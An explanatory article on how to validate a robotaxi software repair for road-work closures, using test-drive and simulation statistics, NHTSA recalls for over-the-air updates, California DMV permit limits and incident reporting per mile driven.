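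The fleet could pass 3,000 closures in less than a week, but a failed repair would put road workers at risk. Fifty test cars with people behind the wheel would be safer. If they drove ordinary robotaxi trips, together they would meet about six closures a day and need 16 months. If the company sent them to closures deliberately, and each car passed ten a night, they would need six nights.

On those six nights, repeated passes through the same closure would add less information than passes through different ones. If one car makes a mistake at a closure, the next probably will too, and 12 of the 13 spring incursions happened on two days. Suppose the test cars pass 30 closures 100 times each without a mistake. If the layout alone determines whether a car makes a mistake, the company has 30 independent results instead of 3,000. It can then be 95% confident only that the software fails at fewer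 than about 10% of layouts. The developers therefore need to test many different arrangements of cones, signs, lighting and workers, and they should count layouts as well as passes.

### Closures in a simulator

A simulator can produce 3,000 different closures overnight, but how many should count depends on which part of the software the developers repaired.

Suppose the car recognises a closure but enters it because the planner puts too much weight on avoiding a lorry. Engineers can give the planner a correct list of cones, workers and vehicles in simulation, then vary the speeds and distances thousands of times. They don't need realistic images, because the test starts after perception. The simulated drivers still have to behave plausibly, which engineers can check against recordings of real traffic beside closures. If the drivers pass this check, engineers can reasonably count most of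 these encounters as evidence about the planner.

Failure to recognise the closure is much harder to simulate. A simulated cone may be cleaner, brighter or more neatly placed than a real one, and the network may respond to those differences. The developers should therefore test recognition on real recordings, which cars can collect by staying in the correct lane as they pass a closure. The new network can then process the recordings on a computer, where its mistakes can't hurt anyone.

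This allows the developers to divide the test into two parts. To keep the total error rate below one in 1,000, they could allow each part one in 2,000. Each part would then need about 6,000 trials without an error for 95% confidence. The planner's trials could be simulated, but the recognition trials would have to use real recordings from many different sites. Confidence in the combined result would be lower, though at least 90%. Neither part would test what happens when the car recognises the closure late, so supervised drives would still have to cover this.

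Reconstructions of past incursions are useful as regression tests. If the November software avoids all 24 reported incursions in simulation, the developers know that it handles those cases. But they will have seen the cases while writing the repair, so the result is only weak evidence that the software will handle the next closure. They could instead use only the spring incursions to develop the repair and keep the 11 autumn ones for the final test. Passing all 11 would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 24% at similar closures, though even one failure would show that the repair was incomplete.

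### Recalls for cars that nobody has to bring in

American recalls work best for defective parts. If a maker has sold cars with weak bolts, it has to find the owners and persuade them to visit a workshop. Engineers can test the new bolt beforehand, and all copies are practically identical, so the share of cars with new bolts is a good measure of how much danger remains.

For a robotaxi, that share reaches 100% almost automatically. Waymo owned all the cars affected by its June recall and finished the update within two weeks. *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA's standard reply to the recall, reminds Waymo to send copies of any letters to owners, followed by eight quarterly and three annual reports. The letter lists no duty to show how often the updated cars still enter closures.

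Recalls also require a company to describe a defect publicly and say when it made its decisions. Without them, outsiders would not know that a change in prediction had caused the school-bus problem. They give NHTSA grounds to check the remedy later and seek a new recall. But this takes time. The school-bus query began almost a year after the update was complete, and by then the software had presumably changed many times.

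Waymo supports further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that companies can update, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. There is a good case for changing these procedures, since it makes little sense to require years of progress reports on an update that took two weeks to install. Only confirming installation would cost the company less but would be of little use to road workers. A better report would state how often the cars encountered the hazard before and after the update, and how often they handled it incorrectly.

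### Permits and incident reports

California's DMV can act more directly because Waymo needs its permission to operate without a driver. It barred the cars from freeways five days after the incident with the highway patrol. In a recall, the company proposes the remedy and can usually keep its cars on the road in the meantime, whereas the DMV's restriction stays until the company has shown that its repair works.

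The restriction was also narrower than the department's response to Cruise in 2023, when it suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits. Rules that California adopted in 2026 let the department restrict part of a permit, so Waymo could continue on ordinary streets, where its injury record is good. A regulator that could only impose a total ban might hesitate to do so over incidents in which nobody was hurt.

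But the order applies only in California. Cars in Phoenix had made similar mistakes in April, and they stayed off freeways in November only because Waymo chose to extend the pause. The published conditions for lifting the order are also vague. "Effective corrective actions" could mean a software update and a presentation, or thousands of supervised passes at hundreds of different closures. The DMV could make its decision easier to check by publishing the number of closures, the variety of layouts and the error rate it requires.

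A regulator also has to learn about problems early enough to act. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists such a report as the reason for its investigation in Santa Monica. The first school-bus investigation began with a news story because no crash had occurred. A system that collects only crash reports would probably have missed the autumn freeway incursions for the same reason. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The DMV will learn of some of these events this way, but only when an officer sees them.

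Incident reports, like crash counts, mean little without the distance driven. The number of accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The same applies to counts of illegal passes and closed-lane incidents. Suppose a company reported 40 illegal passes in 10,000 encounters with stopped school buses before an update, and eight in 20,000 afterwards. The regulator would know that the update had reduced the rate by about 90%, and that the cars were still illegally passing one stopped bus in every 2,500.
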